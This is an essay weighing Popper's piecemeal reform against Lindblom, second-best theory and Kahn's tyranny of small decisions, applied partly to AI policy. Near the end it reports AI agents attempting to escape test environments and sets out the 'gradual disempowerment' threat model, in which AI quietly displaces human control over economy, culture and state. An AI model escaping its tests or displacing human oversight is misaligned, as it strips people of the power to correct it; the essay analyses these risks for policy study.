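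Generation Online's *Piecemeal Social engineering and the politics of the critical rationalist attack*, an unsigned and rather angry left-wing essay, makes one useful point. Popper relies on the everyday experience of individuals, but he does not consider that experience shared by a great many people might also lead them to demand sweeping change. Black South Africans, for example, could conclude from their own experience, without a blueprint, that apartheid had to be abolished entirely.

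In *Reason or Revolution?*, Popper (1970) answered the charge by Habermas and Theodor Adorno that his method committed him to defending the status quo. He welcomed any critic of society, however revolutionary, who wrote plainly and modestly, and granted that revolutionaries may be more sensitive to social ills than others. He also argued that scientists are objective only because they criticise one another in public, not because any of them is impartial. If that is right, trained reformers have no special authority to say what the evils are.

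This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Popper wanted experts to rule, but it doesn't explain how a cleaner on a night shift gets a hearing. Reviewing *After 'The Open Society'* in the London Review of Books in 2012, the political theorist Katrina Forrester found Popper surprisingly uninterested in how to open the discussion to everyone on equal terms.

Popper's former assistant Jeremy Shearmur, who usually defends him, partly agrees. Shearmur (2008), in *Popper's Critique of 'Free-Market Ideology'*, notes that Popper's scheme implicitly leaves the discussion of remedies to specialists, while ordinary people tell them what has gone wrong. Shearmur also doubts that governments learn much from these reports, since politicians seldom admit a mistake before they retire. Shearmur (2023), in *Popper's Open Society and Its Problems*, adds that existing democracies have no good way of turning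 a citizen's complaint into a criticism that officials must answer. Elections are a crude substitute, because a voter who is angry about the pipes but pleased with the schools has only one vote to express both.

Shearmur also worries about the opposite mistake, that reformers may listen to complaints they should resist. In a country with fewer workers per pensioner each year, most people may think it wrong to raise the pension age, cut pensions or tax the young more heavily. Demographers and economists can show that the country must do at least one of these. Shearmur wants experts to explain such limits and take questions about them. In return, he wants citizens to show some critical deference, which he says Popper would not have liked.

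Popper's texts fit the political reading better on the question of who chooses the ends, but he gives citizens a smaller role than that reading suggests. They complain, criticise and vote governments out, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their chief role is to remove bad leaders.

### Lindblom's analysts and Lindblom's partisans

Lindblom's 1959 article advises an administrator who has to compare a few policies before a deadline, and most of his stratagems are meant for that job. His book *The Intelligence of Democracy* (1965) describes a process that needs nobody in charge of the comparison. Officials, parties and interest groups pursue their own aims, bargaining, threatening and giving way to one another, and policy is whatever results. Lindblom called this partisan mutual adjustment.

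In the town with lead pipes, an analyst would compare new pipes, filters and a chemical that coats the inside of the old pipes. If the partisans settled the matter instead, parents might demand new pipes, the water company might prefer the chemical, and landlords might refuse to pay for the stretch under their own land. The council might end up adding the chemical now and replacing the pipes in any street it has to dig up anyway. Everybody could live with that policy, even if perhaps nobody thought it the best.

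Lindblom accepted agreement of this kind as a test of good policy. He pointed out in 1959 that liberals and conservatives in Congress could both vote to extend old-age insurance. Liberals wanted stronger federal welfare programmes, and conservatives hoped that unions would then press employers less hard for private pensions.

The weakness of this process is that a condition becomes a public evil only if someone with influence objects to it. In 1959 Lindblom thought that almost every interest had its watchdog, but by *Politics and Markets* (1977) he was much less confident. He argued that business has a privileged position because governments depend on it to invest, and that the largest questions, such as the distribution of wealth, hardly come up for debate. If he was right, the evils a legislature agrees on are partly those that powerful people do not mind discussing.

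### Why Popper expected people to agree

In "Utopia and Violence", Popper explained why he expected people to agree on the worst evils. Some people experience poverty and disease every day, and others can hear from them what it is like and assess their claims as a judge would. But people know ideals only from their own dreams and those of poets and prophets, so they can proclaim an ideal but can't check it this way.

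In "Public and Private Values", written in the mid-1940s, Popper suggested that a demand is a little more than a personal preference if several major creeds could accept it, especially creeds that otherwise disagree on the issue. Shearmur names liberals, socialists, utilitarians and Christians as the sort of people Popper had in mind.

Cornelissen objects that the wide acceptance of a creed is only a historical fact, and Popper did not think we could learn what is right from history. Slavery shows the problem, because in 1750 the main churches of Europe and its colonies mostly tolerated it. Enslaved people could have described the evil, but few lawmakers asked them.

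The test may also exclude things that most people want. Edward Boyle, a former Conservative education minister, pointed out that free public libraries relieve no obvious suffering. Popper conceded that governments could legitimately do more than his earlier writings suggested. But Shearmur replies that once a government may pay for good things as well as remedies, it has to decide whose idea of the good to fund.

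Popper's own list of evils changed. In the 1940s he wanted governments to end unemployment and equalise opportunities. According to Forrester, he withdrew his support for a full-employment policy in a 1956 letter and no longer aimed at greater equality, and by 1981 he claimed not to care about social inequality. Shearmur replied in a letter to the London Review of Books that Popper never became a free-market ideologue, and had later proposed that the state take 51 per cent of every public company. Popper wanted to reduce poverty throughout. If one person could change his mind about whether inequality was an evil, a whole society will probably find it hard to agree on many evils beyond severe deprivation.

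### Agreement without shared reasons

The bargain over old-age insurance is an example of what the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in a 1995 article, called an incompletely theorized agreement. People agree on a result, and perhaps on a modest reason for it, without agreeing on the deeper principles behind it. One of his examples is a law protecting endangered species. One supporter may think people have duties to animals, while another wants to preserve plants that could yield medicines.

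The philosopher Stephen Toulmin served on the staff of an American commission on medical experiments in the 1970s. He recalled that the commissioners usually agreed on what researchers should be allowed to do to children or prisoners, but disagreed much more when they explained why.

Sunstein thought that such agreements let people with different beliefs live together and show each other respect, and that they leave room for views to change. He also warned that people can agree on something unjust. And an agreement on one case may do little to settle the next. Suppose three legislators ban sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images) of people who have not consented. One cares about consent, one about reputation and one about obscenity. They will disagree about whether an adult may sell deepfakes of herself.

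Sunstein also noticed that people can agree on a principle but disagree about how it applies. They may endorse free speech in a constitution and then quarrel over whether it protects a particular pamphlet. This complicates Popper's claim, because vague ideals are often easy to agree on. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which called for AI that is safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible but didn't require any of them to give anything up. (Vague statements don't always win agreement, since the United States and Britain declined to sign a similar one in Paris in February 2025.) So Popper's claim has to be about ideals specific enough to guide action.

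### Votes on deepfakes and on catastrophes

In American AI policy, the best evidence for Popper's view is the Take It Down Act of 2025. Elliston Berry was 14 when a schoolmate in Texas used AI to turn ordinary photographs of her and her friends into nudes. Her family spent months trying to get the images off Snapchat. She then described this to senators, much as Popper expected people who suffer to do. Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, sponsored the bill together.

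The law makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, whether they are real or made with AI. The penalty is up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Platforms must also remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty.

Here is how it fared beside some broader measures:

| Measure | What it dealt with | Votes | Result |
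|---|---|---|---|
| **Take It Down Act** | Intimate images published without consent | Senate: no objection; House: 409–2 | Signed May 2025 |
| **California's SB 1047** | Catastrophes caused by the most expensive AI models | Senate: 32–1 at first; final votes about 3 to 1 in each house | Vetoed September 2024 |
| **EU AI Act** | Most uses of AI, sorted by risk | European Parliament: 523–46, with 49 abstentions | In force since August 2024 |

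SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, not how people used them, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous.

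SB 1047 aimed to prevent mass death, which nearly everyone agrees is an evil, rather than to achieve an ideal, so the contrast supports Popper less than it seems to. The bill's opponents disputed whether these models were likely to cause mass death and whether the bill would prevent it without unacceptable drawbacks. The votes therefore suggest that people agree more easily about harms that victims can describe than about harms that experts predict. Popper's argument from experience would lead one to expect this, but that won't reassure anyone who thinks the predicted harm is the larger one.

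The European vote also shows that a broad framework can win a large majority. California soon agreed on a narrower law, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

Even on deepfakes, people who agreed about the evil disagreed about the remedy. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which had campaigned for years to make publishing such images a crime, supported the criminal part of the Take It Down Act but opposed the 48-hour rule because it feared that people would use false requests to get lawful material removed. Thomas Massie, one of the two congressmen who voted no, also warned of abuse and unintended consequences.

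The law's enforcement record is still short. In April 2026 an Ohio man pleaded guilty to publishing AI-made images of this kind, reportedly the first conviction under the law. The duty on platforms began only on 19 May 2026, too late for that winter's largest incident. From late December 2025, users of X used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualised images of real women and in some cases children. In January the Senate passed another bill, again without objection, to let victims sue the people responsible. Senators could respond quickly because they had already agreed that such images were an evil, but the first law had not prevented the harm from recurring on a much larger scale.

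### What people tell pollsters

Polls reach people whom legislators may not hear from. A Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025 asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts how much various harms worried them. Among the public, 66 per cent were highly concerned about false information, as were 70 per cent of the experts, and 55 per cent of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions. Job losses highly concerned 56 per cent of the public but only 25 per cent of the experts. The public could be mistaken about job losses, as the technocratic reading might suggest, but experts whose own jobs are fairly safe may also underestimate what it is like to lose one.

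Job loss was a common concern in other polls too. In August 2025, 71 per cent of 4,446 American adults told Reuters/Ipsos they were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 77 per cent feared that it would cause political chaos. In a Quinnipiac poll of about 1,400 adults in March 2026, 70 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 per cent a year earlier.

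Republicans and Democrats are about equally worried about AI. In Pew's June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults that spring, 79 per cent of Republicans and 88 per cent of Democrats said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. The parties disagree more about whether to trust the country to regulate AI effectively. In another Pew survey that year, just over half of Republicans did, compared with little more than a third of Democrats.

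Countries differ more in how much their people worry about AI. In a Pew survey of about 28,000 people in 25 countries in early 2025, the share who were mainly concerned ranged from 50 per cent in the United States and Italy to 16 per cent in South Korea. But some harms seem to worry people nearly everywhere. In a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, 87 per cent wanted stronger laws against AI-generated misinformation. False information was also the AI harm that people in Britain most often said they had encountered, according to a survey of 3,513 residents by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes.

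None of these polls required people to rank the harms. People can easily say they are very concerned about six things, so high numbers for all of them are little help in deciding which to tackle first. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem, hardly anyone named AI.

### When people dispute that it is an evil

The jobs question is harder than the polls suggest, because people who worry about automation may have different evils in mind: lost income, the loss of useful work, or the owners' growing share of the profits. Popper counted both poverty and unemployment among the worst evils, but he changed his mind about inequality, which is the basis of the complaint about profits.

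The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied what happened when American telephone companies replaced operators with mechanical switching in the 1920s and 1930s. Ten years after their city changed over, women who had been operators were more likely to be out of work or in a lower-paid job. Young women who would once have become operators found other work in about the same numbers as before. Few people now regard mechanical switching as an evil, but it harmed the operators. A reformer could have helped them without deciding whether automation was good. If AI leaves the next generation without other work, reformers will no longer be able to help the people harmed without making that decision.

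American politicians have so far agreed mostly on counting the layoffs caused by AI. In November 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner proposed that large companies report the layoffs they make because of AI. The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go much further, with a tax on robots and a 32-hour week at full pay, but found far fewer allies.

AI companionship divides people differently. The laws on companion chatbots concentrate on children and users in crisis, where people easily agree. But an adult who spends every evening with a chatbot and enjoys it doesn't complain. Popper held that those who suffer can judge for themselves, and by that standard there seems to be no evil to remedy.

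In Pew's June 2025 survey, 50 per cent of Americans expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 5 per cent expected it to make them better. Experiments have not settled whether it does. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. Researchers at OpenAI and MIT followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who used a chatbot most were lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

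Suppose a better experiment showed that heavy chatbot users were content but saw fewer friends. Some people would call that a harmless preference, and others would call it a loss the users had stopped noticing. The second group could defend its view only by saying what friendship is for and why a chatbot can't serve that purpose, which means arguing about an ideal.

### Agreeing on evils but not on their order

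Popper told reformers to fight the greatest and most urgent evils first, so they need a ranking as well as a list. Agreement on the list doesn't guarantee one. Suppose a legislature has money to tackle one of three AI harms, and its members fall into three equal groups:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | Fraud | Job losses | Deepfakes |
| **Group B** | Job losses | Deepfakes | Fraud |
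| **Group C** | Deepfakes | Fraud | Job losses |

Every member agrees that all three are evils, but two of the three groups rank fraud above job losses, two rank job losses above deepfakes, and two rank deepfakes above fraud. Whichever harm the legislature chooses to tackle, a two-thirds majority would have preferred a different one. The French philosopher Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

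The members can still reach a decision by voting between two harms and then between the winner and the third. If they vote on fraud and job losses first, fraud wins and then loses to deepfakes. If they vote on job losses and deepfakes first, job losses win and then lose to fraud. So the chair can decide which evil the legislature treats as most urgent by choosing the order of the votes, without changing anyone's mind.

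## When one-at-a-time improvements get stuck

Even people who agree on which evil to tackle first may try the right remedy and reject it, because some remedies work only in combination. Take a town whose centre is full of traffic. The council is considering a ban on cars in the centre and a more frequent bus service. If it bans cars but keeps the old hourly bus, shoppers can't get in and some shops fail. If it pays for more buses but still allows cars, the buses sit in the same traffic as everyone else. If it does both, people get in quickly and the streets are pleasant. Residents might score the four possibilities like this, out of 10:

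| | Old bus service | Frequent buses |
|---|---|---|
| **Cars allowed** | 5 | 4 |
| **Cars banned** | 3 | 9 |

A council that changes one policy at a time and keeps only improvements will stay at a score of 5. The ban alone lowers the score to 3 and the buses alone lower it to 4, so the council would reverse either one. The present arrangement is a local optimum, although the best one is only two changes away.

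The trials would also mislead the council. The ban alone lowered the score by 2 points and the buses alone lowered it by 1, so if the effects added up, doing both would give a score of 2. Doing both actually gives 9. The extra 7 points come from the way the two policies affect each other, which the council can't discover by trying either one alone. A council that checks its results and reverses its mistakes, as Popper advised, will get back to 5 quite reliably. A careless council might leave the ban in place long enough for somebody to think of adding the buses, which would raise the score to 9.

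The council gets stuck only because each change makes things worse when made alone. If frequent buses had scored 6 by themselves, the council would have kept them, then banned cars, and reached 9 in two improvements, even though the two changes interact.

### Alexander's landscape

Alexander, who accuses Popper of offering a false choice between single problems and total reconstruction, uses an idea from biology to explain the danger of getting stuck. In 1932 Sewall Wright proposed picturing all the possible genotypes of a species as points on a map, where the height of each point shows the fitness of an organism with those genes. Natural selection tends to push a species up the nearest hill. Alexander replaces the genes with policies, so height shows how good a society with those policies would be.

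On a narrow reading, Popper's reformer looks for the best policy on one problem at a time. A more generous reading lets the reformer adjust several policies slightly at once, as long as the overall result is an improvement. Alexander argues that even this second reformer, who always chooses the small changes that improve things most, will usually reach a point where no small change helps, even though a far better combination of policies exists.

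How often that happens depends on how strongly the policies affect one another. If they don't interact at all, the map has a single hill and small improvements always lead to the top. In 1987 the biologists Stuart Kauffman and Simon Levin studied the opposite extreme, where the height of each point is unrelated to the heights around it. Ten yes-or-no policies make 1,024 combinations, each with ten neighbours that differ from it in one policy. A combination is a local optimum if it beats all ten neighbours, which happens by chance one time in eleven, so there are about 93 places to get stuck. Real societies presumably lie somewhere in between, but we can't tell where from Alexander's metaphor.

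Alexander's alternative is multifaceted social engineering, in which reformers consider a set of linked problems together and accept that things may get worse before they get better. Alexander compares this to looking round a supermarket to choose the ingredients for one dish. The agenda has to be ambitious enough to achieve what separate improvements can't, but it can't take so long or impose such a burden that people won't put up with it.

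The two examples are Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal and the reforms of Clement Attlee's government after the Second World War. Both leaders had a vision of society without planning every detail, and in both cases a crisis had made voters willing to back changes that vested interests would normally block.

The British reforms were linked. The social insurance plan in William Beveridge's 1942 report, the basis for much of the programme, assumed that Britain would also introduce children's allowances, create a national health service and avoid mass unemployment. Without children's allowances, a man with a large family might get more in benefit than he could earn. The insurance scheme and the National Health Service both started on 5 July 1948. But a health service would have helped the sick even without the new insurance scheme, so Britain could probably have achieved much the same result through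 steps that were each worth taking on their own.

In 1932 Roosevelt called for "bold, persistent experimentation", and said that if one method failed, the government should admit it and try another. This resembles Popper's trial-and-error approach, but at a faster pace. The two cases show that democracies can make several linked changes at once, but not that either country had to pass through a worse state to reach a better one.

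### Changing many pieces at once

In *Re-echoing the Conservatism in Karl Popper's Piecemeal Engineering*, the philosopher Oseni Taiwo Afisi (2020) argues that reformers should change several things at once, mainly because single changes take too long. The paper builds on a 1985 objection by the philosopher Gürol Irzik, who read Popper as telling reformers to change as few things as possible, and by small amounts. Irzik argued that this makes it easier to learn what each change does but gets very little done in a reasonable time.

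Afisi agrees about the pace, and thinks African countries with many social and economic problems need work on many of them at once. But Afisi denies that reformers must then give up learning from their mistakes. Even a single reform is rarely a clean experiment, because society keeps changing around it. Reformers can separate influences that operate at the same time with regression analysis, as social scientists do, or they can compare randomly chosen groups. Afisi concludes that reforming many things at once still counts as piecemeal if people learn from it this way.

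Statistics can do this only if the reforms vary from place to place. If a government bans cars and adds buses in every town on the same day, no method can separate the two effects. If it instead randomly assigns forty towns to get the ban, the buses, both or neither, it can fill in every entry in the table above. The statistician Ronald Fisher recommended designs like this for farming experiments in 1926. Such a design would find the 9 that separate trials miss, but a full trial of ten policies would need 1,024 groups.

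An experiment in Ghana supports Afisi. The economist Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues tested a programme that gave very poor households productive assets such as livestock, along with training, coaching and help with saving. The whole package led to a lasting rise in their incomes. Neither the assets alone nor the savings accounts alone had a similar effect. A government that had tested those two parts separately might well have dropped both.

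### When one flaw has to stay

If the council cannot ban cars because the main street belongs to the national government, it should not make buses more frequent either. Frequent buses are part of the best arrangement, but without the ban they lower the score from 5 to 4.

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a general result of this kind in 1956 and called it the theory of the second best. When an ideal outcome requires several conditions and one of them cannot be met, meeting the others may do no good, or may do harm. Their result is a more exact version of Sen's point that a society with half the features of an ideal one may be worse than a society with none.

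Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, retells their example of a small country that produces one good and imports two others. In the version below, the country grows 90 tonnes of wheat and can trade each tonne abroad for one unit of cloth or tools. The government returns any tariff revenue to the people. Their welfare is the product of the amounts of wheat, cloth and tools they consume, so an even mix is best. A treaty fixes the tariff on tools at 50 per cent in every row except the last, which shows the ideal.

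| Tariff on cloth | Tariff on tools | Wheat | Cloth | Tools | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 38.6 | 25.7 | 25.7 | 25,504 |
| 20% | 50% | 36.0 | 30.0 | 24.0 | 25,920 |
| None | 50% | 33.75 | 33.75 | 22.5 | 25,629 |
| None | None | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 27,000 |

Cutting the cloth tariff from 50 to 20 per cent helps, but abolishing the remaining 20 per cent does harm, because cheaper cloth draws people further away from tools, which they already buy too few of. If people instead used cloth and tools together, so that buying more of one made them want more of the other, the government might do best to subsidise cloth.

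A reformer therefore can't assume that removing an obvious flaw will help. Lipsey gives the example of a poor country that follows expert advice and stops subsidising its sugar growers. Subsidised American sugar then wipes out the local industry, and its workers stay unemployed.

Despite this problem, Lipsey concludes that reform has to be piecemeal. Real economies have so many monopolies, taxes, gaps in information and sources of pollution that nobody can calculate the best arrangement, or even the second best, for the whole economy. Unpredictable inventions make the task harder still. Reformers therefore have to judge each improvement case by case and watch for side effects elsewhere in the economy.

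The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1977 that reformers who don't know the direction of the side effects should do what would be right in an otherwise perfect economy, because departing from that rule in the wrong direction does more harm than departing in the right direction does good. Lipsey replied that this holds only if harm grows at an increasing rate as policy moves away from the ideal, which is not always the case. In *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (2012), Lipsey repeats that the effect of any one change depends on its context.

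The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains that the problem disappears when both people's values and the limits on what they can have are separable. Roughly, this means that the right balance between two things doesn't depend on a third. Lipsey knows of few if any real economies where anyone has shown this. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, an essay from the Mercatus Center, dismisses the theory as a blackboard exercise. Lipsey would partly agree, since he doubts that anyone can calculate a second-best policy for a whole economy. The theory is still useful as a warning to reformers that the flaw they want to remove may be offsetting another one.

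### When small steps do well

Bendor's 1995 model supported Lindblom's advice to attack a problem repeatedly and to have several people work on it, at least when policy areas do not conflict. For example, if a housing department has a 30 per cent chance of finding an improvement each time it tries, it has an 83 per cent chance of finding at least one in five tries. If three such departments work independently and each tries once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 66 per cent. But if each improvement raises housing by 2 points and reduces transport by 3 points, more attempts make the city worse off more quickly.

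Small steps did worse in the model, but Bendor still sees advantages in them. Clausen (2015), in *Jonathan Bendor*, reports Bendor's view that people make many errors when they evaluate something radically different from what they have, and that options similar to existing ones are easier to design. The question is whether these advantages make up for the smaller gains.

In a simple example, half of all proposals are good and half are bad. A small proposal gains 1 point if it is good and loses 1 if it is bad, and officials judge it correctly 90 per cent of the time. A large proposal gains or loses 5 points, but officials judge it correctly only 70 per cent of the time. If they adopt every proposal they judge to be good, they gain an average of 0.4 points per small proposal considered and 1 point per large one. But if a bad large reform lost 12 points instead of 5, large proposals would lose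 slightly on average and small ones would be better. So the case for small steps is good where bad large reforms lose much more than good ones gain, or where officials judge large reforms little better than chance.

In *Cautious Exploitation*, a model of how organisations search, how well deliberate exploration works also depends on how hard options are to judge. Exploration works well when the hard part is finding a good option that everyone will recognise, such as a cheaper battery. It works less well when people can judge an option only by living with it, as with a new way of running schools.

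Success can also make people less adventurous. *Social Experimentation with Interdependent and Expanding Technologies* (Garfagnini and Strulovici, 2015) models forward-looking people who experiment one after another. A successful radical experiment makes similar things easier to try, which improves the prospects for the next experiment. In the longer run, however, it reduces the value of further experiments, and people settle for less ambitious ones. A society could therefore get stuck near its last great success even if everyone thinks ahead.

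### What a reformer can do about it

Lindblom admitted in 1959 that his method may lead officials to "overlook excellent policies" because earlier steps did not suggest them. But he did not think more elaborate analysis would solve this, and he expected policies under either method to be as foolish as they are wise. This is a good answer to anyone who proposes comparing every possible policy, but a weak one for the town council, which has only four to compare.

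Reformers can test bundles of policies without testing all of them. Ten policies make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, far fewer than the 1,024 possible combinations. Reformers can narrow these down further by asking why a trial failed. Shoppers who can't get into town will say they need a bus, and Popper's advice to listen to complaints applies here. Reformers can also skip the bad steps by copying others. In Clausen's example, a hospital whose patients keep missing appointments offers on-site childcare, an idea borrowed from exercise clubs. A council could visit a town that has already combined the ban with the buses.

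But legislators can later repeal one part of a bundle and keep the rest. In 1993 Washington State passed a health reform that required insurers to accept people who were already ill and would eventually have required everyone to be insured. In 1995 the legislature repealed the requirement to be insured before it took effect, but kept much of the requirement to accept the sick. Healthy people could then wait to buy a policy until they needed treatment. By the end of 1999, insurers had stopped selling new individual policies in most of the state.

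Another difficulty is that reformers can't see the whole landscape as Alexander draws it. Before the council tries both policies together, it doesn't know whether they will score 9 or the 2 that the separate trials suggest. Gaus's doubts about distant ideals apply here too, though less strongly, because the council would be moving only two steps away.

The chance of success the council needs depends on whether it can reverse the decision. If the town must keep the change for ten years, and success gains 4 points a year while failure loses 3, the chance of success has to be better than about 43 per cent. If the council can cancel a failure after one year, a chance of about 7 per cent is enough. Popper's caution about large changes is therefore much more persuasive when people can't undo them.

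### Reporting the failures of AI agents

Two linked AI policies show how to use the test. The first would require AI companies to report their agents' serious failures, including near misses such as an attempt to escape a test environment. The second would bar those reports as evidence in suits for damages but let injured people use the underlying logs.

The first policy alone might backfire, because a company that expects every report to end up in court has a reason not to investigate near misses. Regulators could then learn less than they do from voluntary disclosures today. The second policy alone would let companies choose what to report, so they could look open while hiding their worst failures. With both, regulators would hear about problems early and people could still sue over the facts. American aviation combines similar policies. Aircraft operators must report accidents, and courts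 may not use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions in damages suits, though they may use the facts its investigators gathered.

A reformer probably wouldn't get stuck on this pair. A duty to report would be useful by itself for failures that injured somebody, because companies can't easily hide those. Legislators could start there and add the legal protection when they extend the duty to near misses, or they could pass both together. California's SB 53 already does some of this by exempting developers' incident reports from the state's public records law.

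Legislators could also amend either policy if companies reported too little, so they could try the pair without being very confident that it would work. They would need far more confidence to try a pair that included publishing the weights of a very capable model, because nobody could withdraw the weights if the other policy failed.

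## How small decisions add up to outcomes nobody chose

A town stuck at a local optimum keeps what it has, but small decisions can also leave people worse off than when they started, even though each decision looked sensible at the time. The American economist Alfred Kahn (1917–2010) called this the tyranny of small decisions in a 1966 essay. His main example was the loss of passenger rail service in Ithaca, New York, where he taught at Cornell University.

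### The train to Ithaca

The train was slow and uncomfortable, but nothing else reached Ithaca reliably in all weather. In good weather, many people drove, flew or took the bus. The railway no longer earned enough to keep the line open and closed it in May 1959, to the dismay of commuters, according to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016).

Suppose Ithaca has 1,000 residents, and each would pay up to $25 a year to have the train available, counting both the trips they take and the comfort of knowing it will run in a snowstorm. The service is therefore worth $25,000 a year to them and costs $20,000 to run, so it should continue. But the railway sells only tickets for particular trips, and each resident buys $12 worth a year. The railway takes in $12,000, loses $8,000 and closes. If every resident had bought a $20 annual pass instead, the railway would have covered its costs and each resident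 would have been $5 better off than with no train.

Kahn suggested a similar test, in which residents ask themselves how much they would have pledged each year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service. He concluded that he would have pledged more than he actually spent. His answer is weak evidence about the rest of Ithaca, and people easily overstate what they would pay when they won't be charged. If residents really valued the train at $18 each, the railway was right to end the service, even if they missed it afterwards.

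In an ordinary collective-action problem, people know what is at stake but each would rather let the others pay. If the railway had asked Ithaca's residents for pledges of $20, some might have refused and hoped that their neighbours would save the train. But nobody asked, so residents never faced that choice. On a sunny Tuesday, a traveller only had to decide whether to drive or take the train, and could reasonably assume that the train would still be there in January. The railway had to decide whether to keep the train based on thousands of these trips. Kahn pointed out that each choice to drive was also a vote against having a train to choose later.

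Ithaca had both problems, since no single traveller's fares could have kept the line open. But small decisions can add up badly even when one person makes all of them and has nobody else to rely on. Someone who smokes twenty cigarettes a day decides to smoke each one, but may never decide whether to smoke 7,300 a year.

### Marshes, fish and shifting baselines

In *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, the ecologist William Odum (1982) applied Kahn's idea to the environment. Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half their coastal marshland between 1950 and 1970. Nobody planned this loss; landowners and officials converted hundreds of small tracts one by one. Odum thought the public would probably have voted to keep the marshes if anyone had asked. In Florida, people added drainage canals, roads, retirement villages and wells one at a time, which together reduced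 the flow of water into the Everglades and made droughts and fires worse.

Some of Odum's cases are closer to ordinary collective-action problems. Fishermen who caught one more green turtle, for example, knew the species was in danger. The marshes are a better example of Kahn's problem and show how a careful piecemeal reformer could miss it.

Suppose a bay has 100 plots of marsh, and draining any one of them lowers the fish catch by 0.5 per cent of what remains. Catches go up and down anyway, so biologists can't detect a fall of less than 5 per cent. After each plot is drained, an official has them study the effect, and each time they correctly report no measurable harm. By the time all 100 plots are gone, the catch has fallen by 39 per cent. The official changed one thing at a time and watched the results, as Popper advised, but each step did too little harm to detect.

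Popper also relied on people to complain, but they may not notice what they have lost. *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?* (Diamond, 2003) lists four ways groups go wrong, one of which is failing to perceive a problem that has already arrived. In 1995, the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described one reason for this, which he called shifting baselines. Each generation of fisheries scientists treats the stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measures losses from there, so nobody adds up the losses across generations.

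Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues found the same thing in a 2005 study of 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest fishers named five times as many depleted species as the youngest did.

Shifting baselines also weaken Lindblom's serial policy-making, because officials who return to a problem every few years are likely to compare it with how it stood last time. But a new sense of what is normal doesn't prove that people have lost anything valuable; few city dwellers, for example, miss horse-drawn traffic.

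### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could lead to an outcome like this for humanity as a whole, without any AI system rebelling. They say institutions serve people partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, so they have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. This need is easy to overlook because no economy or state has ever done without people. If employers and governments replace human labour and judgement one task at a time, each replacement may save money, but together they remove the need for people.

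In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output, so businesses mostly sell to people who earned their money by working. If one company does better by letting AI choose its suppliers, its rivals have to follow. Young people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes the remaining workers easier to replace. In the milder version of this future, people live well on investments or state benefits but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In the worse version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford some necessities.

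**Culture.** Ideas have always needed people to spread them, and a belief that ruined a community usually disappeared along with it. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas could keep a harmful one in circulation even if it ruined the people who believed it. They could also produce new versions of harmful ideas faster than people learn to resist them. A mostly harmless early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, later models were trained on those posts, and some could then adopt the character after a few lines of prompting.

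Governments need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-funded state to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments often answer less to their citizens. Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxing people and 20 per cent from AI companies. If bad schools lower people's taxable income by a tenth, it loses 8 per cent of its revenue. Once the proportions reverse, the same damage costs it only 2 per cent, and the finance ministry has much less reason to worry about schools.

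Regulators would struggle to say when any of this became dangerous. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control that no single AI system or event causes. Much of the work would therefore come later, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their basic needs.

### Whether people would let it happen

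Machines have been replacing workers for two centuries, and most workers have found other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the thinking to people, but AI may be able to do the new jobs too. In a simplified model they present, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do everything. If that is right, a period of high wages would not be a sign of safety.

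Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes things worse, such as companies using their profits to lobby, but Jedlička thinks they leave out feedback that could slow AI down, such as organised resistance. Jedlička adds that some of the most serious disruption may come not only from very advanced AI itself but from how people react to its expected arrival. Bank customers who believe their bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and people who expect AI to take over may likewise change what happens.

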